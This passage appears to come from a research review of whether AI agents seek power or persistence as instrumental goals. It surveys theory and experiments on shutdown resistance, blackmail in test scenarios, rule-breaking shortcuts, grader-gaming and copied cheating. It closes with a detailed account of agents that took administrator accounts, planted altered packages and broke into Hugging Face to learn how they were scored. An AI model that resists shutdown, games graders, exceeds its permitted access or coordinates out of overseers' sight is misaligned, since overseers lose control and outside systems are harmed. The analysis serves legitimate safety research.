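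Gallow then asks how much we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if her desires were sampled at random from all possible desires. He proves that in a one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. The counting example gave the same even chance when the agent lost its later choice. But when Sia faces a series of choices, she tends to prefer options that leave more choices open later, and in many cases she tends to keep her current desires. She is also somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

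Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. All else being equal, she is more likely to play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing. The preference for open options can therefore lead an agent to risk its own existence. An act may also remain improbable despite a small bias towards it. Gallow notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

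Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly distinguishes what would help an agent realise its goals from what the agent will pursue. He writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He mainly argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

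Thorstad does not deny that agents may pursue power on a smaller scale, and he says he hopes to keep receiving a monthly salary. Unlike a salary, an unauthorised account on a company server is wrong, but it still falls far short of world domination. His objection therefore weakens the argument for catastrophe much more than it weakens the explanation of an ordinary foothold.

He also thinks language models understand human values too well to pursue badly stated goals at any cost. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task with tools. OpenAI's agents had presumably learned a lot about why breaking into computers is wrong, and they still broke into Hugging Face.

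### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against these criticisms. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

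Surviving usually leaves an agent more powerful, in this sense, than being destroyed. A destroyed agent can affect nothing, so it has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could normally bring about that same lottery by doing nothing. A foothold, such as an extra account, would also make the agent more powerful if it took no resources to create and nobody could discover it, because the agent could always leave it unused. But if creating the account risks detection, the agent loses some futures it had before, including those in which nobody has reason to suspect it. Neither position then offers every option the other does, so Tarsney's simplest results no longer apply.

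He proves that this problem has no general solution. An agent might have to choose between two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one does better in the first position, where it is certain of a good result, than in the second, where its chance is five sixths. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is one half rather than one third. No ranking of the two positions by power could predict the choice without some information about the agent's goals.

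Tarsney concludes that the thesis is partly true but may have little predictive use, except for agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete control over events. Nearly every goal gives some reason to want such control. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world of many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want. Agents working on a company's guarded servers are in such a world. He also considers agents that dislike seeking power. Such an agent might refuse even a very useful foothold, and Tarsney does not claim that developers will fail to train agents that way.

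### Starting from the task instead of random goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, avoids random goals altogether. Aaron Clark, a researcher at Eastern University in Pennsylvania, starts with a goal that the agent can reach only by continuing to operate for some time with the same objective. If people can stop or redirect the agent before it finishes, their ability to intervene lowers the expected result. Suppose v is the probability that they intervene and L is the average loss when they do. The expected loss is

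d = vL

In the earlier example, v is 20% and L is 100, so d is 20. The foothold reduces d to 5. This calculation applies to one particular task and doesn't show what most possible goals would favour. Clark can accept Gallow's finding that random desires do not produce a bias towards survival, because in Clark's argument the need to keep operating comes from the task.

The reply is sound under its conditions, though Clark admits that stating them all makes the claim nearly true by definition. The conditions exclude some important cases. An agent that can delegate the rest of its work, or start a process that no longer needs it, does not have to keep operating. The claim also assumes that the agent sees no benefit in correction. An agent that expects people to step in mainly when it has made a mistake or misunderstood its objective may get a better result by letting them.

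Even when the incentive exists, Clark does not claim to know what the agent will do. It might behave well so that nobody wants to stop it, make itself hard to do without, influence the people in charge, or try to remove their control. The choice depends on the drawbacks of each option. He concedes to Gallow that no prediction follows from an argument that establishes the direction of an incentive but not its size.

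### Instrumental goals as part of the design

If the task supplies the incentive, it may be a mistake to treat every instrumental goal as a fault in the agent. Fourie (2025) argues this in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, using Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping on because people made it for that. Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from design, training and use.

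Aristotle calls something hypothetically necessary if a given end requires it, as a house requires bricks and beams in a suitable arrangement. In the same way, Fourie argues, a long task where resources are scarce may require an agent to acquire them, even if no designer listed this as a goal. He calls such instrumental goals structural. Others may arise by accident, when training, a user's request and the surrounding software combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Aristotle's example of an accident is a man who goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt.

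Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals as features of complex systems rather than expect to eliminate them like software bugs. He suggests, among other measures, shortening a system's planning horizon so that it has less need to preserve itself or gather resources. This fits Turner and colleagues' observation that an agent that optimizes only for its next reward has no special preference for keeping its options open.

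But the comparison with a house makes instrumental goals sound more inevitable than they are. A house can't stand without structure, but an agent can often finish its task without an unauthorised account, and Bostrom claims only that certain things improve an agent's odds of reaching its goal. Developers might also remove one harmful way of meeting a need while the need remains. Fourie's distinction is more useful for explaining particular cases. A foothold that the task called for would probably reappear if someone removed it and ran the agent again, while one that arose from a chance combination might not.

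### When the argument predicts behaviour

The argument lets an observer expect some attempt at persistence, even without knowing the agent's task, when the agent has a long task that it cannot hand over, will need its present access again, and knows a way to keep it. The agent must also expect the foothold's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, have no equally good permitted alternative, and place too little weight on rules or correction to hold back. Bostrom warns that even then the specific action may be hard to predict, since a capable agent may find methods that nobody else has considered.

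Propagation requires more than persistence does. Other machines must have something the task needs, such as information or computing power, and it must be worth the added risk of getting caught. For full replication, the agent also needs somewhere to run the copy and some assurance that the copy will continue the same work.

Without these conditions, the argument shows at most that an agent has some reason to persist or spread. Gallow's example of a short task is an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. An agent on a longer job may have an incentive to keep its access but not act on it, because it expects to be detected, accepts a rule against doing so or would welcome correction. Only tests can measure how often current models act on such an incentive, because neither the theorems nor the replies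 to them show how much weight a trained model gives to its task.

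## Do tests show models persisting as a means, or for some other reason?

Finding that a model kept access it should have given up does not show why it did so. If the model kept the access because it helped with its task, it should do so more often when access is useful than when it is useless. An agent acting from habit, or copying another agent, might keep it either way. The most informative experiments therefore change only how useful a forbidden step is. Such experiments are rare, and they mostly concern forbidden shortcuts in general, of which persistence is one kind.

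### Told to copy, or left to choose

The Toronto worm replicated because its makers told it to, so it is evidence of what a small model can do, not what models are inclined to do. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) makes the same distinction between capability and propensity. It notes that leading models in earlier tests acquired computing resources, copied out weights and kept themselves running, but the testers had prompted them to or supplied software that helped.

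A 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model falls somewhere in between. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages suggesting it would be replaced. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of tests, and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Nobody had told it to do either. When Apollo removed the strong wording, attempts to disable the monitoring fell below 1%. Apollo described this as a test of whether the model could recognise such options, so it is weak evidence that o1 would copy itself in ordinary work.

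### Seven jobs with a forbidden shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and his co-authors tried to measure propensity. Each of their seven tasks puts an agent in a small simulated workplace with files, policies and tools. The agent can do the job the official way or take a shortcut that would normally break a rule. In three tasks, the shortcut resembles persistence. The agent can disable the cost controls that are about to end a training run, keep a virtual machine usable after its scheduled removal, or hide notes for future sessions. In the other four, it can draw on a restricted reserve to make an audit pass, take credits from another team, submit a job under an account it was not assigned, or override a maintenance stop.

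The prompt describes the job but does not mention the shortcut. Automatic checks of the files and services record whether the agent finished the job and whether it took the shortcut, so the result does not depend on the agent's own report.

Every task comes in eight versions. The baseline forbids the shortcut and leaves the official route open. The others add monitoring, make the policy vague, call the task critical, call it critical and add an existential threat, permit the shortcut, permit it but make it useless, or block the official route. Ten models each tried every version of every task three times, which gives 168 samples per model and 1,680 in all.

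Agents took the shortcut in 86 of these, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The main comparisons came out as follows:

| Change to the task | Compared with | Change in shortcut rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Policy made vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
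| Task called critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential threat added | Critical task | −0.5 |
| Shortcut made useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

Blocking the official route raised the number of samples in which the agent took the shortcut from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. This is what we would expect from means-end reasoning, because an agent that wants to finish the job has most reason to break the rule when nothing else will work. In the other 173 samples the agent did not take the shortcut, and most of those agents left the job undone.

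The last row of the table is a more direct test. The published differences imply that agents took the permitted shortcut 17 times in 210 when it helped and only once when it didn't. A habit of taking shortcuts should have shown up in both versions. Because the rules allowed the shortcut in both, this comparison doesn't measure how readily an agent breaks a rule for something useful.

The transcripts support the same conclusion. Reviewers, mostly other AI models, confirmed that the agent took a shortcut to get the task done in 83 of the 86 cases. In 78 of these, the agent's own remarks connected the shortcut to the task, and in 74 it had tried the official route first. In one pair of runs, GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, GLM-5.1, both cut back services and asked for an extension, but were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and remarked that the finance department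 could reconcile the transfer later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. Both had the same incentive, so the difference must lie in how they treated the rule, at least in these runs.

The evidence for persistence is weaker. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and only one of them, the virtual machine task, involves anything like a foothold. That task also produced all three cases that the review did not confirm, including two in which the checking software apparently recorded a file read as a write. The jobs were short, with one agent working alone, so the agent had little future access to protect.

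*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security company Irregular, describes agents doing more ordinary office work in a simulated company, where they looked up documents, fetched files for a backup server and drafted social media posts. In a meaningful fraction of runs, agents that met a security control got past it. Depending on the task, they gained access to a restricted document, took administrator rights and turned off protective software to finish a download, or got confidential details past a filter. The system prompts did not mention hacking, but in the social media task a malicious user asked for a post containing the confidential details.

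Each of these acts removed an obstacle to the agent's assignment, so they fit the instrumental explanation well. None of them gave the agent lasting access or made a copy of it. Irregular's list of contributing causes also includes several unrelated to how useful the act was: prompts telling agents to find a way past errors, security knowledge picked up in training, and pairs of agents encouraging each other.

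### A model that did it less after training

If models work out such steps because they pursue goals, we might expect reinforcement learning to make the behaviour more common, since it trains them to succeed at tasks. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They used OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released saved versions from many points in training, and gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of the smaller OLMo-3 model. The prompts covered evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of itself and several kinds of deception. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed the behaviour.

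The rate was 25.0% after training on example answers and rose to 38.2% after training on pairs of answers, with one marked as better than the other. Reinforcement learning came next. The rate peaked at 46.1% about 200 steps into it, then fell to 11.8% in the final version. A larger OLMo-3 model's rate also fell, from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end, though the versions in between were not tested.

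This is a real difficulty for the view that reinforcement learning must steadily produce such behaviour, but much less of one for the view that some kinds of reinforcement learning do. OLMo-3 earned rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, and Alparslan and colleagues point out that solving these gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. But extra access may increase the reward of an agent that trains with tools on shared servers.

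The measurements also have problems. The models only wrote answers and had no system to act on, and some prompts invited the behaviour, including one that asked for steps people "may not immediately notice". A second AI judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers overall but only 55% at the peak. The experimenters also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If later versions reasoned for longer, the cap could have cut off some answers before they reached a plan, lowering the score even if the model's inclinations hadn't changed.

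### Unclear instructions

The longest-running dispute over a rival explanation began with a shutdown experiment. In May 2025, Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. It still did this in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow itself to be shut down. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

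The models had a set of problems to finish and faced a shutdown that would stop them finishing, and the original prompt didn't establish which took priority. A model that disabled the shutdown script might have been protecting its ability to finish, or it might have interpreted the instruction to finish as the one to follow. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published a reanalysis making this argument. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite it as evidence that unclear instructions and sensitivity to wording explain much of the resistance to shutdown.

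In new tests that October, Palisade told models that shutdown took priority over everything else. Resistance fell but persisted in several models, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, still interfered in about 90% of runs. The ambiguity explanation therefore fits the results well for many models but poorly for Grok 4, because a clear instruction should have removed any misunderstanding.

Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that nobody would ever run them again. The instrumental explanation doesn't easily account for this either. A shutdown leaves the maths problems unfinished whether or not someone runs the model again, so an agent that cared only about the problems would have little reason to react to the extra warning, unless it expected to resume work on them later. The model might have put some value on continuing, or the warning might have made the situation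 resemble a familiar kind of story.

To tell whether agents break a rule because it is ambiguous or because breaking it helps them finish the task, a test must make the rule clearer without making the forbidden step less useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this on a small scale, with the two Gemini models and the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles and not break policy cut this to 4 of 18, although the shortcut was still the only way to finish. Letting agents finish by reporting the obstacle through an accepted route also cut it to 4 of 18. Both the clarity of the rule and the usefulness of the shortcut therefore seem to affect how often agents take it, but 18 runs per condition are too few to compare the two effects precisely.

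Some of the remaining cases are hard to explain as misunderstanding. One agent acknowledged that transferring credits was outside the standard procedure, then transferred 500. In other cases the two explanations combine, because an agent that is unsure whether a rule applies may choose the interpretation that helps it do the job.

OpenAI found a much larger effect after the July 2026 intrusions. In some tests, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the harness and instructions of its commercial products, including directions to stay within bounds. Because the harness changed along with the instructions, the comparison does not isolate the effect of clearer instructions, but it does show that whether these models break in depends on their circumstances.

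### Habits that training rewarded

A model may also carry a habit over from training into situations where it no longer helps. OpenAI looked for such habits by reviewing the reasoning and actions recorded in the training runs behind the models involved in July. Various kinds of cheating had increased over those runs. Most of it was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history, but some went further. One agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, and could only send test inputs to it. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied the original into its submission and received a positive reward.

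Probing outside the bounds of the task also rose, and was particularly common when a tool or internet connection the agent expected was missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but there are too many to catch every one. Training on a broken task encourages improper behavior, because an agent gets the reward if it finds some improper way through and nothing if it stops.

OpenAI also wanted these models to be tenacious, and they rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. The longer they worked, the more they turned to methods outside the rules. Time alone would produce some of this pattern, even if agents weren't deliberately saving the risky options until the safe ones had failed. An agent with a fixed 1% chance of probing at every step would probe at least once in about 10% of ten-step runs and 63% of hundred-step runs, without any planning. To distinguish deliberate calculation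 from the effect of time, one would have to compare runs of equal length, some with a working official route and some without. Message-board activity was concentrated on unsolved tasks, which favours calculation as an explanation, but agents probably also spent longer on those tasks.

In the training record, habit shows most clearly in how agents collaborated. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool began exchanging messages through shared systems. Some had first left notes there as a memory aid or to test the system, and others found the notes and inferred that other agents were using it too. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat over the run that OpenAI examined, but more serious cases, such as passing along data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks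 the behaviour spread from training with the official tool, where working together earns reward.

None of this excludes means-end reasoning. Training may have made spare credentials or shared notes the first thing an agent thinks of, while the agent still judges whether they would help. Researchers can test for pure habit by giving the trained model a task that offers extra access but no use for it. If the model takes the access anyway, and a version trained without the rewards for probing does not, then habit explains the behavior. A rise in this behavior within a single training run can't show this, because a model that was getting better at spotting useful opportunities would produce the same rise.

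### Pleasing the grader

An agent might put getting a high score ahead of completing the task. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is easily confused with it. Reward-seeking means working out what would score well and acting on that. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and even a simple program with no representation of the score can do it. A reward-seeker may not cheat at all if it expects the grader to catch cheating.

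A reward-seeker and an honest worker often do the same thing, so watching them is not enough to tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that doesn't care about the grader should behave much the same whichever set it was trained on.

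They applied this to versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run, which is strong evidence that this model had come to care about its grader. They found a similar but less even trend in coding tasks, where nothing moral was at stake and the documents described only style preferences.

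In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Alparslan and colleagues got a consistent result on the same family of models. This suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning on a model depends a good deal on what the training contains. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may detect that it is being tested. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user.

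Reward-seeking competes with only part of the instrumental explanation. An agent that breaks into a server to learn how its work will be scored is using access as a means, whether its goal is to solve the problem or to get a good score. The two goals predict different behavior once the agent has something that will pass. If it wanted the problem solved, it should then lose interest in the grader. But OpenAI found that models in the July group sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs so that the automatic grader would not notice that they had cheated, which helps the score but does nothing to solve the problem. They stated this aim openly in their chains of thought.

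Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid being changed by further training and so protect some other goal. Their method cannot tell these motives apart, because both kinds of model follow the grader for as long as it has power over them. To distinguish them, researchers would have to see what a model did when it was sure the grader no longer had that power.

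### Stories and hacking manuals

Language models learn from human writing, including novels about machines that resist being shut down and technical accounts of how people broke into systems. A model could resist shutdown because machines do so in stories that resemble its situation. Irregular makes a related point about technical writing. Most employees stop when they see an "access denied" message, but security researchers look closer, and models trained on a lot of security research often do the same.

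The best-known tests are open to this suspicion. In June 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Several models threatened to expose him. Blackmail over an affair is a common television plot, and the models may have been following it.

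According to Chin, Anthropic later reduced the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19% by training Claude on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This shows that such material can affect the behaviour, but not that stories about badly behaved AIs originally caused it. Because the training combined stories with principles, the reduction also can't be attributed to the stories alone.

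In the original test, Claude attempted blackmail more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when its reasoning treated it as a test. This may count against play-acting, but it doesn't settle the matter, because characters in stories also take their situations to be real.

A cleaner test would vary how dramatic the scenario is while keeping the incentive the same. *Instrumental Choices* comes close to this. Calling the task critical did not change how often agents took the shortcut, and adding an existential threat barely changed it, but making the shortcut useless nearly eliminated it. Agents that were following a script should have responded to the more dramatic versions. For everyday shortcuts, then, usefulness looks like a much better explanation than imitation of fiction. Palisade's result with the warning of permanent shutdown points the other way, and stories may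 matter more when the scenario is about the model's own survival.

The influence of technical writing is harder to separate from means-end reasoning because both contribute to the same action. A model can work out that an unauthorised account would be useful only if it has learned from such writing that these accounts are possible. But something other than the writing has to determine which of the options it has read about the model chooses.

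### Copying from other agents

Agents can also learn from each other while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested how readily cheating spreads. The agents wrote programs for problems in which one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. They could report the fault, submit honest code that failed the test, or write code tailored to it, which their instructions forbade.

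Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers two reasons why agents copy an accepted cheat. They may take its acceptance as permission, or they may simply learn from it how to cheat. Permission clearly matters, because adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen a cheat, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. But seeing how to cheat matters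 too, because when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw one still cheated.

The experiment doesn't show whether these agents copied a teammate or reasoned about means and ends, because honest code always failed and so the cheat was useful in every version. A calculating agent that sees a teammate's trick succeed learns that the trick works and that nobody punishes it, two of the things it would need to know before trying it. An experiment could separate imitation from calculation by showing agents a teammate's foothold that could do nothing for their own task. Agents that made one as well would be imitating.

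How long the influence lasts matters for persistence, since a foothold or a note may outlive the agent that left it. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Cheating therefore spread mostly through visible examples, which had much less effect once agents could no longer see them.

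Other agents can also limit the spread. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no agent objected. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had marked the cheat as accepted.

### Selection without a plan

All the explanations so far concern what goes on in an agent when it acts. Selection, by contrast, can make a trait common because attempts that have it do well, even if no agent ever considers whether the trait is useful.

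Suppose an agent leaves a spare account in 20 of 100 training attempts. It succeeds in 12 of those 20 and in 32 of the other 80. If training simply reproduced the successful attempts, 12 of the 44 would include the account, so its share would rise from 20% to about 27%. Biologists express this with the Price equation. When training passes each attempt on unchanged, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

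where z is 1 if the attempt has the trait and 0 if not, w is how much weight training gives the attempt, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to go together. Here it gives 0.032/0.44, or about 7 percentage points.

The equation doesn't depend on whether the account caused the success. Thorough agents, for example, might both succeed more and leave more accounts behind. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple simulated learner whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, although it had no effect on the reward, and one that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. A trait that never appeared could not spread, no matter how closely it would have been associated with success.

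Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several laboratories, turns this kind of reasoning into a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. People could apply the method to unauthorised access itself. Suppose attempts with a spare account succeed more often. Researchers could then disable the accounts as soon as the agent makes them. If the accounts cause the extra success, the advantage should disappear. If success stays the same, the accounts were hitchhiking, meaning they accompanied success without contributing to it.

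Selection and means-end reasoning can both explain persistence, because selection may have produced the reasoning. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that training will favour a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behaviour gets the pattern selected. Asking what would work, or what the grader will reward, helps on almost every task, whereas a fixed habit helps only on the kind of task it suits. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. The same argument should apply to working out useful means. Experimenters could test the resulting prediction that models trained on a narrow set of tasks will show more fixed habits, while models trained on many will respond more to whether a foothold helps.

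In an argument about "personality self-replicators", selection happens through copying rather than training. An agent's character depends partly on text, such as its prompt and stored notes, and text is far easier to copy than weights. Two versions of such a file might start with 100 copies each. If one happens to make agents pass it on slightly more often, so that its numbers grow by 10% a round while the other's shrink by 10%, after 20 rounds there will be about 670 copies of the first and 12 of the second. This can happen even if no agent wants its file to survive and the people who wrote the file didn't intend it.

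If this were happening, the surviving files should contain whatever gets them copied, even where it interferes with the agents' work. Agents that copied files as a means would drop the parts that did not help. The evidence so far is mixed on whether notes can pass a disposition from one agent to another. Vaid's fresh agents received the notes but picked up very little of the cheating, which suggests that successive copies of such files would often lose the trait that was supposed to get them copied.

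## What were the footholds for in the incidents of July 2026?

The experiments described so far gave agents short jobs and little access worth keeping. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked for days on tasks that many could not solve, on a network they shared with thousands of other agents. They gained lasting access to systems at several companies, though nobody had asked them to. Many of them wrote down why they wanted this access, so the case is unusually useful for learning what the footholds were for.

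### A test with missing solutions

In each ExploitGym task, the agent has to use one specified flaw to break into a target machine and bring back a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the break-in worked. METR reports that agents were clearly told not to use any other way in and that they would fail if they did.

Many of the tasks had no permitted solution. METR cites the test creators' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited with the specified flaw. The agent that started the main message board thought its task was one of these, because the program discarded the faulty output before anything could use it.

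Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. If OpenAI counted each task once, the board covered at most about 213 tasks, including at most about 15 of the 700 solvable ones. With any more tasks, 93% of the total would be more than 198. This fits the finding of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues that agents turn to forbidden shortcuts mainly when the official route is blocked.

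### From a missing file to Hugging Face

Agents wrote the first improvised notes simply to get files. On May 12, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a message on Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Two weeks later, agents looking for a file set up a relay on Hugging Face's public hosting service and first used it to search the web for that file.

On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts within ten minutes of each other. They then ran commands on the server itself, until the agents' heavy traffic brought it down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, with at least tens of thousands of agents.

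The main message board began late on July 8, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on the internal model that OpenAI had trained for tenacity and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

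Within an hour of the first message, one agent had suggested how the test generated its flags, and another later confirmed it. After that, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR and its partner in the investigation, Redwood Research, as saying that nearly all the agents' effort went into convincing this scorer. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

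The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented the check they expected, so an agent could have passed by handing in the flag. The whole intrusion was meant to get around an obstacle that did not exist. The argument for instrumental goals allows for this mistake, because it depends on what an agent expects to help, so an agent can have a reason to create a foothold that turns out to be useless.

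On July 10, agents searching for clues found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. On July 11, one agent obtained files from Hugging Face's servers, and another ran its own commands on them. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. When the attack began, 533 agents had already spent at least four hours on the board, and more than 90% of them joined in. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, after most of them had stopped running.

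### What each foothold gave the agents

OpenAI's account describes what the agents could do with each piece of access. METR's transcripts are better evidence of why the agents sought it, but they cover little outside July 7 to 13.

| Foothold or onward move | What it gave the agents | What it served |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts on Artifactory, June 26 | Lasting control of the package store | Running commands there; the reasons for wanting this to last are poorly documented |
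| A customer's rented machine at Modal, a cloud company, July 9 | Freer use of the internet | Online research, and a base for reaching Hugging Face |
| A user's account at an unnamed storage company, July 9–13 | Storage outside OpenAI | Keeping credentials, tools and results |
| Hugging Face users' credentials, July 10 | Entry as existing users | Looking for records of other test runs, and so for clues about scoring |
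| Control script on Hugging Face's workers, July 11 | Continuing control of those workers | Sending further commands and collecting the results |
| Place on Hugging Face's private network, July 12 | A way past network restrictions | Reaching source code and other protected data |
| Administrator rights on the rebuilt Artifactory, July 13 | Control of the package store again | Listing its users and permissions; METR is unsure of any further use |

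The evidence of purpose is weakest for the account that staff found on July 5, although that account looks most like a traditional back door. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and OpenAI describes what the administrator access made possible but not why the agent created a lasting user. On July 9, agents also obtained access tokens that were valid for a year, far longer than any of their runs. They might have chosen that period because they wanted access for its own sake, or it might have been the default setting.

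There is much more evidence about the attack on Hugging Face. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. When asked for one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate.

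The classifier also found that 66 agents had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials and that 44 were exploring opportunistically. These motives fit the instrumental explanation less well. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something interesting. The agent that first ran commands there reasoned that the logs of earlier attempts might contain new ideas even if every attempt had failed. An agent can reason from means to ends this way without knowing the steps in between, but a trained habit of collecting access would look much the same.

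One agent's behaviour separates the two a little better. The newcomer with the large budget, which had taken over the first agent's projects, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also supply the test's target machines. It sent other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack. If access had been valuable to it regardless of the task, the missing connection should not have mattered. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

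It sought that connection because of another project. Agents had altered copies of impossible targets so that the specified flaw could break them, and had got some of these copies into Artifactory's store under the name of a trusted program. The agents were trying to make their test easier, whereas criminals who slip altered software into a trusted store usually want to infect whoever installs it. The danger to others was similar, since another workload could have loaded the altered program, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

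### Did the agents try to preserve themselves?

Like Omohundro's chess robot, OpenAI's agents sometimes protected themselves. They saved notes on the board so the notes would survive a reset. One agent set up a trip-wire to learn about the scorer, then removed it minutes before submitting its work because it thought the risk of spoiling its result was too high.

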